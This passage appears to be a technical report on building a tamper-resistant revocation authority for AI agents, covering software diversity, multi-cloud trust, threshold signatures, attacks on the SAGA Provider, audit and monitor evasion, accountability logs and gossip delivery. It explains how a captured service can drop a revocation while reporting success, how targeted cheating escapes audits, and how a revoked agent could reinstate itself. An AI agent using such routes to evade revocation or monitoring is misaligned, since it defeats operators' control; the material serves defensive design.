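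The most favourable case was a server that had no extra applications and that an attacker could reach only over the network. On such servers, Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 shared 85 flaws, OpenBSD and FreeBSD 33, and Debian and Red Hat 13. About a third of the 55 possible pairs, including Debian and OpenBSD, shared none. Systems from one family tend to share code, so choosing different families matters more than choosing different products.

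Garcia and colleagues find it encouraging that only seven flaws affected four or more of the systems. But a flaw in three systems is already too many for a revocation authority that tolerates two captures, and 50 flaws affected at least three. Of the seven most widespread flaws, three let a remote attacker run commands with high privileges. Another three, including the most widespread, which affected six systems, could knock machines offline. These flaws also matter because silencing three replicas would break the quorum.

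All these systems are now old, and the database records only flaws that people found and reported. The counts are better evidence of which kinds of system share flaws than of how many flaws a modern pair shares. Garcia and colleagues also assumed, pessimistically, that an attack on a shared flaw works on every system that has it.

Using different systems also slows the attacker. An attacker who has found one unknown flaw can repeat the attack across seven identical replicas almost immediately. If the replicas differ, the attacker needs several unknown flaws at once, and the maker may fix the first before the attacker finds the last. AI is probably weakening this protection, because language models can now find old flaws in heavily reviewed software such as Firefox and OpenBSD. The same tools help defenders if they find the flaws first.

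### Programs that language models rewrite

N-version programming stayed rare outside safety-critical work mainly because of its cost. Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in it, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes. In *PatchyBFT* (2026), Vogel, Berger and Kapitza applied it to agreement protocols, the kind of program that a revocation authority runs. They had several language models rewrite existing implementations of three protocols, one function at a time. Each rewritten function had to compile, pass the original tests, work alongside unmodified replicas, and differ from the original in both source and machine code.

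The method replaced up to 65% of the lines, at less than ten cents per successful rewrite. In one case, a model removed a bug that had let one replica impersonate another, without being told about it. Throughput barely changed, and four fully diversified replicas ran for 24 hours without a fault.

Vogel and colleagues had to remove seven of the 1,224 rewrites in the stress test. Three were faulty by themselves. The other four caused problems only in particular combinations, when the replicas had to replace a crashed leader, so testing each replica alone would have missed them.

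Vogel and colleagues say they cannot show that the remaining faults are independent. Another of their examples suggests why this is difficult. A model noted in its reasoning that one implementation calculated a quorum size wrongly, but it left the error in place because a correct fix would have changed how the function connects to the rest of the program. In this way, a mistake in the overall design can pass into every variant, however different the machine code looks. Stronger models are now available, but they would face the same obstacle under the same restriction.

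### Several clouds under one administrator

Servers rented from four providers and running four operating systems still have a single point of attack if a developer manages them all from one account, because anyone who steals the developer's credentials can enter every cloud. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) starts from this problem. Giving other organisations control of some of the servers solves it, but this is slow. Meta, for example, at first needed months to bring each new advertiser into a joint computation.

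The messaging service Signal has built one of the best-documented systems that split trust across clouds. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system protects the keys that users need to recover their messages. It divides each key among three clouds, each using a different kind of secure hardware to hide a program's memory from the machine's owner: Intel's SGX in Microsoft Azure, AMD's SEV-SNP in Google Cloud, and Nitro in Amazon's cloud. Each cloud runs seven replicas, but the paper rightly counts each cloud as a single trust domain.

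An attacker has to defeat all three domains simultaneously to obtain the keys. Connell and colleagues use "simultaneously" to mean within the time it takes to learn of a flaw and replace the affected hardware environments. By July 2024 they had released an initial version to millions of users and were still rolling out the complete system. The servers cost a quarter of a US cent per user per year, and recovering a key takes 365 milliseconds, so splitting trust over three clouds need not be expensive or slow.

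However, secure hardware from different makers can still share a weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published an attack that uses a device placed between the processor and its memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes it as extending earlier work on older memory to DDR5, the current standard. The attack works against both Intel's and AMD's secure hardware, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. The attacker needs physical access, so capturing machines in two clouds still means getting into two sets of buildings, but the research has to be done only once.

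Secure hardware also comes from only a few makers. If the seven replicas use hardware from three makers, at least one maker supplies three or more replicas, and the three-cloud argument applies again. Secure hardware can add protection, but the guarantee should not depend on it alone.

### What diversity costs

Every additional version adds code that can be attacked. If each of seven versions has a 0.1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to about 0.7%. The extra versions are worth this risk if an attacker needs three replicas, but not if one is enough, as it is for reading data that every replica stores in full. If each replica has a 1% chance of being captured, an attacker has a 6.8% chance of capturing at least one of seven. For the example company, the data at risk include the list of which agents may access which systems, which would help an attacker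 choose targets.

Signal avoids this by splitting each key so that no two clouds together can reconstruct it. This reduces availability, because recovery needs all three clouds to be working. Connell and colleagues accept this because exposing a key is worse than a delay. A revocation authority has the opposite priority, since it must keep working during an attack, so it cannot simply copy Signal's design.

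Repair also becomes slower. If the protocol itself contains a mistake, developers must fix and test every version separately, then test the combinations. Vogel and colleagues recommend discarding all the rewrites and generating new ones after a far-reaching change. Slower repair gives an attacker more time to compromise a third replica.

More variety is therefore not always better. *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a survey, reports a study of a design that passes each request through several operating systems. Three variants gave the fewest vulnerabilities affecting availability and integrity. An authority of seven replicas needs at least four versions before diversity helps, so three is not the right number there, but the same trade-off applies.

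Replication reduces performance more than diversity does. When Laws and colleagues replicated their whole agent-governance service with Byzantine agreement, throughput fell to about 1% of the original. Their hybrid design uses that protection only for the agents with the most privileges and can keep the delay to about twice the original.

### Auditing a claim of diversity

Suppose the company claims that its seven replicas, spread over four clouds, can tolerate the capture of any two. To check this, an auditor should list everything that can change each replica's behaviour or switch it off, then count how many replicas each item affects. If an item affects three or more, the claim does not cover the capture of that item. The replicas may be split 2/2/2/1 across both clouds and operating systems, yet all depend on the same update server and login service. The system would then tolerate the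 capture of any one cloud, but an attacker who captured the login service could reach all seven replicas.

The list has to include suppliers' suppliers, as Cloudflare's outage showed, and the auditor shouldn't rely on the company's own labels. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) proposes a related rule for networks of organisations that deal with AI agents. The rule caps the share any one group may hold and identifies groups from records of who endorsed whom, rather than from what members declare. Kroehl's company sells such a system, and one organisation still runs its registry, a dependency that an auditor should record.

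Two tests help find what the list has missed. To find shared causes of outage, the company can switch off each provider and the login service in turn and check that the remaining replicas still approve grants and sign revocation orders. To find shared control, it can give a tester one administrator's credentials and count how many replicas the tester manages to alter. Neither test reveals an unknown bug that all the replicas share.

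For outsiders who cannot inspect the company, Dauterman and colleagues propose that secure hardware in each domain report a digest, or short fingerprint, of the code it is running. Earlier digests stay in a log to which the hardware can only add entries, so a developer cannot quietly install malicious code and then remove the evidence. In their prototype, signing took 15.8 milliseconds inside the secure hardware and 10.2 milliseconds without it.

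Their check requires the same digest from every domain. Matching digests are good evidence that nobody has tampered with a replica, but they also prove that all the replicas run the same code and so have the same bugs. A company with four versions would need to publish four approved digests, and auditors would have to read four programs. Auditors could still miss a well-hidden backdoor in an update, so Dauterman and colleagues suggest that developers of highly sensitive systems consider giving up the power to push updates. A revocation authority that did so would be safer from its own administrators, but would have no quick way to repair a flaw that an attacker was already using.

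## Keeping the revocation authority honest when part of it is captured

Careful placement makes it harder to capture several replicas at once, but the company still has to plan for an attacker who holds one or two of them. A captured authority can discard a revocation while confirming it to the operator, so a dangerous agent keeps running. It can also revoke agents that should keep running, or send contradictory statements to different gateways, so that agent 18 looks revoked to its owner and valid at the gateway it is attacking.

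*CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) describes similar attacks on web certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In one attack, a revoked certificate still looks valid to some browsers, and the paper calls this a "Zombie certificate". The opposite attack makes a valid certificate look revoked to chosen victims, which blocks the website for them. The certificate's owner may not notice either attack, because only the victims receive the false answer.

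### Choosing the number of signatures

Gateways accept a statement only if t of the n replicas have signed it, because if they believed any single replica, one captured replica could do all of this harm. An attacker who has captured fewer than t replicas cannot forge a statement alone, since at least one signature would have to come from an honest replica.

An attacker can block a statement by keeping captured replicas silent. If c replicas refuse to sign, the remaining n − c cannot produce the statement when n − c < t, so the attacker must capture at least n − t + 1 replicas.

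| Signatures required, out of 7 | Captured replicas needed to forge | Captured replicas needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 (revocation order) | 3 | 5 |
| 5 (heartbeat) | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

Each additional required signature means an attacker must capture one more replica to forge a message, but one fewer to block it. If the attacker may hold two replicas, t must be at least 3 to prevent forgery and at most 5 to prevent blocking. The company requires 3 signatures for a revocation order and 5 for a heartbeat. An attacker who captures a third replica can therefore revoke any agent, and can also stop every agent by withholding heartbeat signatures. This failure is serious, but it stops too many agents rather than too few.

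The rule covers only what captured replicas can do alone. The captured pair can keep the heartbeats going with help from honest replicas that have not yet received the revocation order, so three signatures on the order don't confirm that agent 18 will stop.

Signed receipts can provide that confirmation. Each replica sends one to the operator after it has recorded the revocation and stopped signing heartbeats for agent 18. If the operator receives *a* receipts, at most 2 come from captured replicas, so at least *a* − 2 honest replicas have stopped. At most 7 − (*a* − 2) = 9 − *a* replicas might still sign. They cannot reach five signatures if 9 − *a* < 5, so the operator needs five receipts. The five honest replicas can supply them even if the two captured replicas send none. An attacker who delays messages can still hold the receipts back, but the operator then knows that the revocation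 is incomplete and can try another route, such as phoning the people who run the replicas.

### Revocations need no agreed order

Revocation orders may reach different machines in different sequences. Suppose gateway A receives the order revoking agent 18 and then the one revoking agent 42, while gateway B receives the order for agent 42 first and then the order for agent 18 twice. Both gateways end up with the same list, because the sequence in which entries are added doesn't matter and repeats change nothing. CTng relies on this property. Each update marks newly revoked certificates with a 1, and the browser combines it with its stored record by a logical OR, so no later update can turn a 1 back into a 0.

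The replicas can therefore sign revocation orders without running the agreement protocol. An attacker who delays enough messages can stall agreement and stop the company from approving new grants, but any three replicas that receive the operator's request can still sign a revocation order. The list doesn't have to grow forever, because gateways can delete a revoked grant's entry once the grant has expired by every clock and they would refuse it anyway.

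Reinstatement breaks this arrangement. If one gateway receives "revoke agent 18" followed by "reinstate agent 18", and another receives the same messages in the opposite order, the first accepts the agent and the second refuses it. To prevent this, the replicas would have to agree on which message came later. Never cancelling a revocation is simpler. If the company wants agent 18 back, it issues a new grant with a new identifier, and the agreement protocol already orders grants.

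Replicas must also agree on the order of requests to enforce usage budgets. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) lets users limit how often other agents may contact theirs. In its example, one colleague's calendar agent may obtain 15 keys, each of which opens one period of contact. Suppose the agent has obtained 14 and requests another from two replicas at the same moment. Each replica's record shows one key remaining, so if both approve, the agent ends up with 16.

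### SAGA and its Provider

SAGA, the most fully tested of these designs for governing agents, depends heavily on one central service, the Provider. A user proves to the Provider that they are a real person, registers an agent, and uploads a batch of one-time keys for it. When another agent requests contact, the Provider checks the owner's contact policy, subtracts one from that agent's allowance, and gives it one key. The two agents use the key to derive a shared secret, and the receiving agent issues a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.

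After that, the agents communicate without the Provider. This keeps the system fast. With ten requests per token, SAGA's overhead in three test tasks was 0.165 seconds, at most 0.6% of the total time. But it also limits revocation. Blocking an agent at the Provider denies it new keys, but the receiving agent checks only the token's owner, expiry and request count. An agent that already holds a token can therefore keep using it until it expires or reaches its request limit. A larger request limit means fewer trips to the Provider, but it lets a blocked agent keep using its token for longer.

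Syros and colleagues assumed that the Provider follows the protocol. Laws and colleagues dropped that assumption and ran 16 attacks, sorted into six categories, from inside a captured Provider.

| What a captured Provider can do | An attack that Laws and colleagues ran | Attacks in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Shut users out | Change a new user's password before storing it | 2 |
| Hide who is responsible for an agent | Register a user without checking that a real person is behind the account | 1 |
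| Leak private data | Copy email addresses and passwords for the attacker | 2 |
| Stop owners from managing their agents | Drop a revocation and report success | 2 |
| Allow forbidden contact | Hand over all of a target's one-time keys at once | 4 |
| Block permitted contact | Subtract too much from an agent's allowance | 5 |

All three kinds of harm appear here. In one variant of the discarded-revocation attack, the database applies the owner's policy change to a different agent and reports success. The intended target stays reachable, and the other agent may lose contacts it needs. In another attack, the database leaves the stored policy intact but uses an altered version whenever a malicious agent asks for access, so inspecting the database would reveal nothing wrong.

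Rebuilding the Provider does not undo all the damage. An agent that has already received all of a target's one-time keys can try to open new sessions without going back to the Provider. A user whose registration the attacker corrupted may stay locked out, because SAGA allows each person only one account and the corrupted record occupies it.

### Four ways to protect the Provider

Laws and colleagues built four defences. SAGA-BFT replicates the Provider with Byzantine agreement. SAGA-MON adds a trusted verifier that compares the requests entering the Provider with the changes in its database. SAGA-HYB uses SAGA-BFT for the most privileged agents and SAGA-MON for the rest. SAGA-AUD relies on users' test requests.

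| Design | Performance relative to SAGA | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA-BFT | About 1% of the throughput | Captured replicas can still leak data |
| SAGA-MON | About 95% of the throughput | The verifier and its records have to be trustworthy |
| SAGA-AUD | About 85% of the throughput | Tests can miss cheating aimed at one agent |
| SAGA-HYB | About twice the delay | Most agents depend on detection after the fact |

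The 1% figure looks prohibitive, and a full deployment might perform even worse. In these speed tests, Laws and colleagues replicated only the database, which they say accounts for most of the overhead, and they ran their machines as containers on a single computer. The figure also reflects one particular agreement-based database, BigchainDB, so another implementation may do much better or worse.

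The overhead is easier to accept for a single task. In a simulated deployment across three continents, SAGA added about 0.3 seconds to a task and SAGA-BFT about 2.5 seconds, while the language models took between 8 and 34 seconds. The example company needs agreement only for grants. Its 200 agents require 20 heartbeats a second, each of which needs five signatures but no agreed order. Running every heartbeat through an agreement protocol would use most of the system's capacity unnecessarily, since the signatures are enough.

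Monitoring adds little overhead because the verifier does not take part in decisions. It attaches an identifier to each request and waits a short time for the matching database change. A successful reply with no matching change means someone suppressed the request, and a change with no matching request means someone inserted it. With a 100-millisecond wait, the verifier detected every attack in a 60-second test. The same check would catch even a single discarded revocation. However, the verifier is another component that must be trusted, and it needs a complete record of traffic and access to the database's storage. An attacker who also captures the verifier can suppress the alarm.

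### Audits miss a single chosen revocation

Auditing doesn't require a trusted insider, since any user can do it. Each SAGA-AUD cycle has four tests. The auditor tries to register with invalid credentials, revokes an agent and then tries to reach it, attempts a forbidden contact, and attempts a permitted one.

The expected detection time is the interval between cycles divided by the chance that one cycle catches the Provider:

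δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m).

With four perfect tests every 15 seconds (δ = 15, m = 4, q = 1) and a Provider that cheats on a tenth of requests (α = 0.1), the expected time to detection is 15 / (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 44 seconds. An attacker who wants a 90% chance of going undetected for one minute would have to cheat on fewer than 0.7% of requests.

These figures are too optimistic for revocation, because only one of the four tests involves revoking an agent. If the Provider cheats on a tenth of revocations and handles everything else correctly, m is effectively 1 and the expected time rises to 150 seconds.

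An attacker that wants to protect agent 18 has no reason to cheat at random. Even if it cannot tell auditors from ordinary users, it knows agent 18's name, so it can suppress that one revocation and process every other request correctly, including all the tests. For the tests, α is then zero, the denominator becomes 1 − 1 = 0, and the expected detection time is infinite no matter how often the tests run.

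If the owner asks the Provider about agent 18 directly, a captured Provider could answer "revoked" and keep giving out the agent's details to everyone else. To discover this, somebody has to compare the answers that different parties received.

### Using signed records to expose contradictions

Public append-only logs make such comparisons practical. The log's operator regularly signs a short fingerprint that depends on every entry. With a few additional values, a reader can check that an entry is in the log, or that nothing has been removed since an earlier fingerprint. The major browsers already support such logs for web certificates through Certificate Transparency, which covers the issuing of certificates but not their revocation. Korzhitskii, Nemec and Carlsson (2022), in *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency*, propose recording revocations in the same logs, which would leave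 a permanent history of them.

The log's operator can also cheat by signing a promise to add an entry and then leaving it out, or by keeping two versions of the log and showing them to different readers. Each reader's checks still pass because the reader compares new fingerprints only with those it saw before.

Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used an automated proof tool to examine whether Certificate Transparency and its variants can identify everyone responsible for a false certificate without blaming anyone innocent. Certificate Transparency alone can do so only if the logs are honest. Auditing the logs' signed promises removes this assumption, but gossip between readers does not. For example, gossip misses an entry that an operator leaves out of every copy of the log, because all readers hold the same fingerprint. Someone who kept the signed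 promise can still prove that the entry is missing.

The receipts from the replicas can serve the same purpose. Suppose replica 2 signs a receipt stating that it recorded agent 18's revocation at 14:10:00, and then signs a heartbeat for agent 18 dated 14:10:20. Anyone who holds both statements can show that replica 2 broke the rules, even to someone who doesn't trust the holder. An honest replica that keeps its records intact never produces such a pair, and nobody can frame it without forging its signature. The company should therefore store the replicas' individual signatures. Some schemes combine them into one signature that does not reveal who signed, which saves space but discards this evidence.

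The operator holds the receipt and a gateway holds the heartbeat, so the two must be brought together to be compared. Gossip can do this if gateways pass on the heartbeats they accept as well as the revocation orders they receive. This kind of comparison has been proposed for web logs, but Kong and colleagues report that nobody has standardised or deployed it.

CTng builds comparison into the system through organisations called monitors, which collect signed updates from the logs and certificate issuers and forward them to one another. Two different updates from one issuer for the same period prove that the issuer misbehaved. Before signing an update, a monitor waits long enough for any conflicting update to arrive. Browsers apply the threshold rule to the monitors, accepting an update only if f + 1 of them have signed it, where f is the number that may be dishonest. At least one honest monitor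 has therefore checked each update that a browser accepts.

Readers will find it harder to compare the authority's statements if the authority also carries their messages, because it can show them different statements and alter whatever they send each other. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) studies this problem in messaging systems. Signatures would prevent tampering, but users need one another's keys to check them. People who lose their phones have to get new keys, normally through the same untrusted server, which could hand out false ones.

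In Fortress, a user who has lost a key contacts one acquaintance through a separate channel, for example by scanning a code in person. The user's direct contacts accept the new key only after a majority of the user's contacts have confirmed it. Kucherenko and colleagues prove that either all users then output the same data for each period, or at least one honest user obtains a publicly verifiable proof that the server cheated. They also prove that users cannot frame an honest server.

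The proof assumes that all users are always online, that they act in synchronised rounds, and that the attacker has compromised at most one user in any neighbourhood of contacts. Gateways meet the first two conditions better than people with phones do, although an attacker who can cut links will violate them. The example deployment should install the gateways' keys during setup, and should not let the revocation authority distribute the keys or carry all the gateways' messages.

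### The evidence arrives after the harm

A gateway that acts on each heartbeat as it arrives may admit agent 18 before anyone has compared that heartbeat with the receipt. Even perfect proof against replica 2 can come too late to undo a deletion or a payment. Treitz makes the same point about Certificate Transparency, which exposes misbehaviour but does not prevent it. Its logs typically have up to 24 hours to add an entry they have promised.

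The alternative is to compare first and act later, as CTng does, at the cost of a delay for every update. Kong and colleagues prove that a revocation by an honest issuer reaches every honest browser within

2M + 4c + (3 + 3d)r,

where M is the length of an update period, c the largest clock error, r the longest message delay, and d the number of steps between the two monitors furthest apart. With the ten-minute periods of their experiments, clocks and messages accurate to within one second, and all monitors directly connected, the limit is 20 minutes and 10 seconds. In tests with 32 monitors, the exchange took about 33 seconds. Periods can't be shorter than that, so the limit stays above one minute. That would be a great improvement for web certificates, but it is slow for a misbehaving agent that makes several calls a second.

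Gateways should obey a properly signed revocation order at once and check afterwards whether the replicas should have issued it. Waiting for comparison first only gives the agent more time.

Late evidence is still useful for repair, because it identifies the replica that the company has to rebuild. It is less useful as a deterrent, because a proof against replica 2 identifies only the machine, and the person who broke into it may remain unknown. Certificate issuers, by contrast, have reputations to lose, and evidence from public logs helped expose rogue certificates issued by Symantec.

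### Preventing false revocations

Acting on orders immediately makes false ones more dangerous. Two captured replicas cannot sign an order alone, but an attacker can deceive honest replicas into signing one, for example with a stolen operator account or fabricated reports of misbehaviour. Stopping an agent can also be unsafe. Laws and colleagues warn that blocked communication can cause critical failures in important workflows, and that some of the resulting errors may be irreversible.

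Researchers faced this problem long before AI agents, in ad hoc networks, where radios relay one another's messages without fixed infrastructure. A captured radio might drop messages, so the others need a way to exclude it. One approach is voting, in which the network excludes any radio that enough others accuse. Voting resists a few false accusers, but it is slow and requires enough witnesses nearby.

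A faster method, which researchers call "suicide", lets one radio exclude another immediately, but only by excluding itself as well. This discourages frivolous accusations, but an honest mistake could remove two good radios from a network of ten.

*Zigzag*, by Chen, Patankar and colleagues, proposes a milder version. Each radio has a trust score between 0 and 1. If a radio with score A accuses one with score B, both lose βAB, where β, between 0 and 1, reflects the accusation's seriousness. With scores of 0.8 and 0.5 and β = 0.5, each loses 0.2. A trusted authority later reviews the accusation. If it upholds the accusation, the accuser regains its loss and receives a bonus equal to a fraction γ of what the accused lost. Otherwise, only the accused recovers its loss. Because γ is less than 1, two malicious radios can't build up trust by accusing each other.

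The scheme depends on the quality of the review. An honest radio gains on average from accusing a malicious one only if γ times the chance of conviction exceeds the chance of acquittal. With γ = 0.5, the reviewer must convict malicious radios more than two-thirds of the time.

These methods transfer poorly to AI agents. If an attacker may control all 200 agents, a vote among them is worthless. Penalising accusers doesn't help much either, because an attacker can sacrifice captured agents to remove useful ones. The company can let agents report misbehaviour, but it should reserve revocation for operators and monitoring systems that the agents do not control.

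Limiting the number of revocation orders can contain the damage from a stolen operator account. An exact limit across the whole authority would be a usage budget and would require the replicas to agree on the sequence of orders, but each replica can enforce its own limit. Suppose every honest replica signs at most k orders an hour from any one account. With two captured replicas, each order still needs at least one honest signature, and the five honest replicas supply at most 5k signatures an hour. The attacker can therefore obtain at most 5k orders an hour from the stolen account. With k = 4, the attacker can revoke at most 20 of the 200 agents in the first hour.

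The same limit would obstruct an operator who urgently needs to stop all 200 agents. The company could exempt mass revocations that two operators approve from separate accounts, so one stolen account isn't enough to bypass the limit. After a false revocation, the company reviews the request and issues a new grant. The agent can resume work only once five replicas approve that grant, so an attacker who can also stall agreement among the replicas can prolong a brief interruption.

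## Calculating how fast and how surely gossip delivers a revocation

Even after three replicas have signed the order against agent 18, the agent can keep working at any gateway that has not received the order. *VERA* treats the delivery time as a "propagation budget" but does not specify how to meet it. A designer using gossip can calculate that budget from the number of gateways, the number of peers each one contacts, and the number of gateways an attacker has silenced.

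### What a gateway does with an order

In the simplest form of gossip, an order spreads through the gateways in a single wave. Each gateway that receives it takes four steps:

1. It compares the order with those it has already accepted and drops an exact copy.
2. It checks that three replicas have signed the order, and discards it if they have not.
3. It stores the order and refuses agent 18 from then on.
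4. It sends the order to k other gateways, chosen at random.

A gateway must check an order's signatures before recording its identifier. Otherwise, an attacker could send a badly signed order with the real order's identifier, and the gateway would later drop the real order as a duplicate.

Push, pull and push-pull gossip run in rounds, and each gateway makes one random contact per round. Only gateways that have the revocation order push it, but every gateway has to keep pulling even when there is no news, because it can't detect that it has missed an order.

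Gossip already carries similar notices among AI agents. *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes a system in which agents that get no reply from another agent spread a message evicting it. An agent that learns of its own eviction announces itself again, which cancels the eviction. This is a sensible way to correct a false alarm about a crash, but a revoked agent could use it to reinstate itself.

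### Repairing what a wave misses

In *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance*, first presented in 1987, Demers, Gealy and colleagues (1989) studied these methods for a directory that Xerox copied to several hundred servers. In one method, a server stops passing on an update after contacting a set number of servers that already had it. In simulations with 1,000 servers, stopping after one such contact left 18% of the servers without the update. Stopping after five left 0.12%, or about one server.

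That one server may never get the update, because the others have stopped sending it and nothing prompts the server to request it. Demers and colleagues therefore ran a slower background process called anti-entropy, in which each server regularly picked another at random and the two resolved any differences between their records.

Pull is much better than push for repair. Suppose a fraction p of the gateways lack an order. With pull, a gateway still lacks it after the next round only if it lacked it before and asked another gateway that also lacked it, so the fraction falls from p to p². If 10% lack the order, the next three rounds leave 1%, then 0.01%, then 0.000001%. With push, a gateway without the order has to wait for another gateway to contact it. Even when nearly all gateways are pushing, about 37% of the gateways that lacked the order before a round still lack it afterwards.

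Demers and colleagues show that this background process delivers every update to every server with probability 1, provided that repeated messages eventually get through. To avoid sending whole databases each time, two servers can exchange their recent updates, then compare checksums and look further only if these differ. A checksum is a short number computed from all of a server's records.

When two servers disagreed in Xerox's earlier system, they mailed the correct entry to every server, including those that already had it. For a part of the directory stored on 300 servers, these repairs could produce 90,000 messages a night, which the network could not carry. A gateway that finds a gap should therefore fill it and perhaps start a new round of gossip, but not write to everyone.

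Deletion was also a problem, because if a server simply erased an entry, the next exchange with a server that still had it brought it back. Demers and colleagues replaced deleted entries with "death certificates", which spread like any other update and cancel old copies. They had to guess how long to keep these, and suggested 30 days as an example. Gateways don't have to guess how long to keep a revocation order, because they can discard it once the grant it revokes has expired.

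### How many rounds push needs

When few gateways have the order, nearly every push reaches one that lacks it, so the number of gateways with the order doubles each round. Doubling from 1 to 1,000 takes log₂(1000), or about 10 rounds.

The doubling slows as more pushes go to gateways that already have the order. Near the end, almost all 1,000 gateways are pushing, and all of them miss a particular gateway with probability (1 − 1/1000)^1000, which is about 1/e, or 37%. Each round therefore divides the number of missing gateways by e, and reducing it from 1,000 to 1 would take ln(1000), or about 7 rounds. Adding the two phases gives

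log₂(n) + ln(n) ≈ 10 + 7 = 17 rounds.

This estimate adds two rough phases, but it is very close. *Asymptotics for Pull on the Complete Graph* (Panagiotou and Reisser, 2021) reports a more exact result for push, with an average about 1.18 rounds higher than this estimate. For 1,000 gateways, the average is then 18 rounds.

A designer who used the average as the time limit would miss that limit in almost a third of revocations. The same reasoning, applied round by round, gives a chance of about 30% that at least one gateway still lacks the order after 18 rounds. The chance falls to 5% after 20 rounds, 0.1% after 24, and less than one in a million after 32.

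Doerr and Kostrygin (2023), in *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited*, derived the average for all three forms, with and without failing calls, up to a constant number of rounds. They also proved that the chance of a long overrun shrinks exponentially. Their formulas give these values for 1,000 machines, before that constant:

| Form of gossip | Rounds if every call succeeds | Rounds if 30% of calls fail |
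|---|---|---|
| Push | 17 | 23 |
| Pull | 13 | 19 |
| Push-pull | 9 | 12 |

Pull no longer finishes rapidly when calls fail. If 30% of calls fail, a gateway that lacks the order has at least a 30% chance of still lacking it after each request, no matter how many others have it. Captured gateways that never answer have much the same effect as random failures, as long as gateways choose their peers at random.

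These figures also assume that a gateway can answer any number of calls in a round. If it can answer only one, Doerr and Kostrygin find that push-pull slows from about 9 rounds to about 12, even without failures. Captured gateways could use up an honest gateway's capacity by flooding it with requests, so each gateway should limit how many it answers from any one peer.

### How many gateways one wave reaches

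A single wave is faster than push because each gateway contacts several others at once. With k = 10, it reaches 1,000 gateways in about five hops. But each gateway forwards the order only once, so the wave may end before reaching them all.

If all 1,000 gateways forward the order to 10 others, they send 10,000 messages. One random message misses gateway G with probability 999/1000. All of them miss it with probability

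(1 − 1/1000)^10,000 ≈ e^−10 ≈ 0.000045.

With 1,000 gateways, each order misses an average of 0.045 gateways. The misses are nearly independent, so the chance that every gateway receives the order is e^−0.045, or about 96%.

This shortcut ignores the possibility that a group of gateways forwards only to itself and to others that the wave never reaches. *Probabilistic Reliable Dissemination in Large-Scale Systems* (Kermarrec, Massoulié and Ganesh, 2003) proved that such groups have little effect in large networks, where nearly all failures come from single machines that nobody picked. If each machine forwards to k = ln(n) + c recipients, the probability that the wave reaches every machine approaches exp(−e^−c) as n grows. Here ln(1000) is 6.91, so c is 3.09 and the probability is again 96%.

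Suppose that 300 gateways are captured and silently drop every order. The 700 honest ones send 7,000 messages, still spread over all 1,000 gateways. A given honest gateway receives none of them with probability e^−7, or 0.00091. On average, 0.64 of the 700 honest gateways are missed, and the chance that the order reaches all 700 is e^−0.64, or about 53%.

When a wave fails, it usually misses only one or two gateways. Kermarrec and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations of 10,000 machines, each sending to 13 recipients. Complete deliveries became much rarer once more than 20% of the machines had failed, but messages reached close to 100% of the working machines even when half had failed. That coverage would be excellent for a software update but is not enough for a revocation, because a revoked agent can try one gateway after another until it finds one that still accepts it.

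The company can make delivery more reliable by having each gateway forward the order to more recipients. With 300 silent gateways, forwarding to 20 recipients raises the chance of complete delivery to 99.94%, and forwarding to 30 reduces the chance of failure to less than one in a million. Each gateway must choose its recipients at random again for every order. If gateways kept fixed lists, as the agents in Deochake's simulation did, the same machines would miss every order.

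### A deadline from a wave and repeated pulls

Repeated exchange achieves the same reliability without a larger wave. Suppose messages between honest gateways arrive within 100 milliseconds, and each gateway pulls from a random peer once a second. With 300 silent gateways, a wave with k = 10 takes about six hops, or 0.6 seconds, and misses 0.64 honest gateways on average.

A missed gateway almost always gets the order at its next pull unless it picks a captured peer, which happens 30% of the time. After 12 pulls, the average number of honest gateways still without the order is about

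0.64 × 0.3^12 ≈ 0.0000003.

So all 700 honest gateways have the order within 13 seconds of the first one receiving it, except with a probability below one in a million. The 13 seconds are counted from the first honest gateway because an order sent only to captured gateways is not passed on. The replicas should therefore send the order to many gateways at the start.

### The assumption behind these figures

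The deadline rests on a liveness assumption with three parts:

- Honest gateways stay connected through honest gateways, so that a chain of working links leads from any one of them to any other without passing through a captured machine.
- Gateways choose their peers in a way that the attacker can neither influence nor predict.
- Every message between honest gateways arrives within a known time.

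Delivery can't be guaranteed without connectivity, because some honest gateway may never receive the order, however long the others keep gossiping. The speed calculated above also requires that any honest gateway can contact any other directly. If the 700 honest gateways were arranged in a line and could contact only their neighbours, an order might need 699 hops.

If the attacker can bias the choice of peers, the round counts and percentages no longer hold. The order still arrives eventually if each gateway keeps contacting its honest neighbours from time to time, but an attacker who controls all of a gateway's peers can isolate it. Eugster, Guerraoui and colleagues point out in *From Epidemics to Distributed Computing* that uniformly random choice is hard to ensure when each machine knows only some of the others. This is a problem for networks of millions, but a company with 1,000 gateways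 can avoid it by giving each one a complete, signed list of the rest.

If there is no known limit on how long messages take to arrive, the 13-second deadline no longer holds, and we can only say that the revocation arrives eventually. As long as the messages do arrive, a wave still reaches every gateway with the same probability, and pulls still deliver the revocation to any gateways the wave missed.

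### Gossip for revoked identity documents

*Distributed Attestation Revocation in Self-Sovereign Identity* applied gossip to revocation in 2022. In self-sovereign identity, people hold their own digital identity documents, and anyone can check a document without contacting a central service. In this design, a client sends its neighbours the latest version number it holds from each issuer, a neighbour requests the revocations it lacks, and the client sends them, signed. Each client stores revocations only from issuers it trusts.

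In a simulation, spreading 340,000 revocations, the number of identity documents lost in the Netherlands each year, among 100,000 clients took up to 160 seconds. Much of that time probably went into moving data, because the batch is about 11 megabytes and takes over a second to send once at the simulated speed. A single order revoking an agent would be far smaller.

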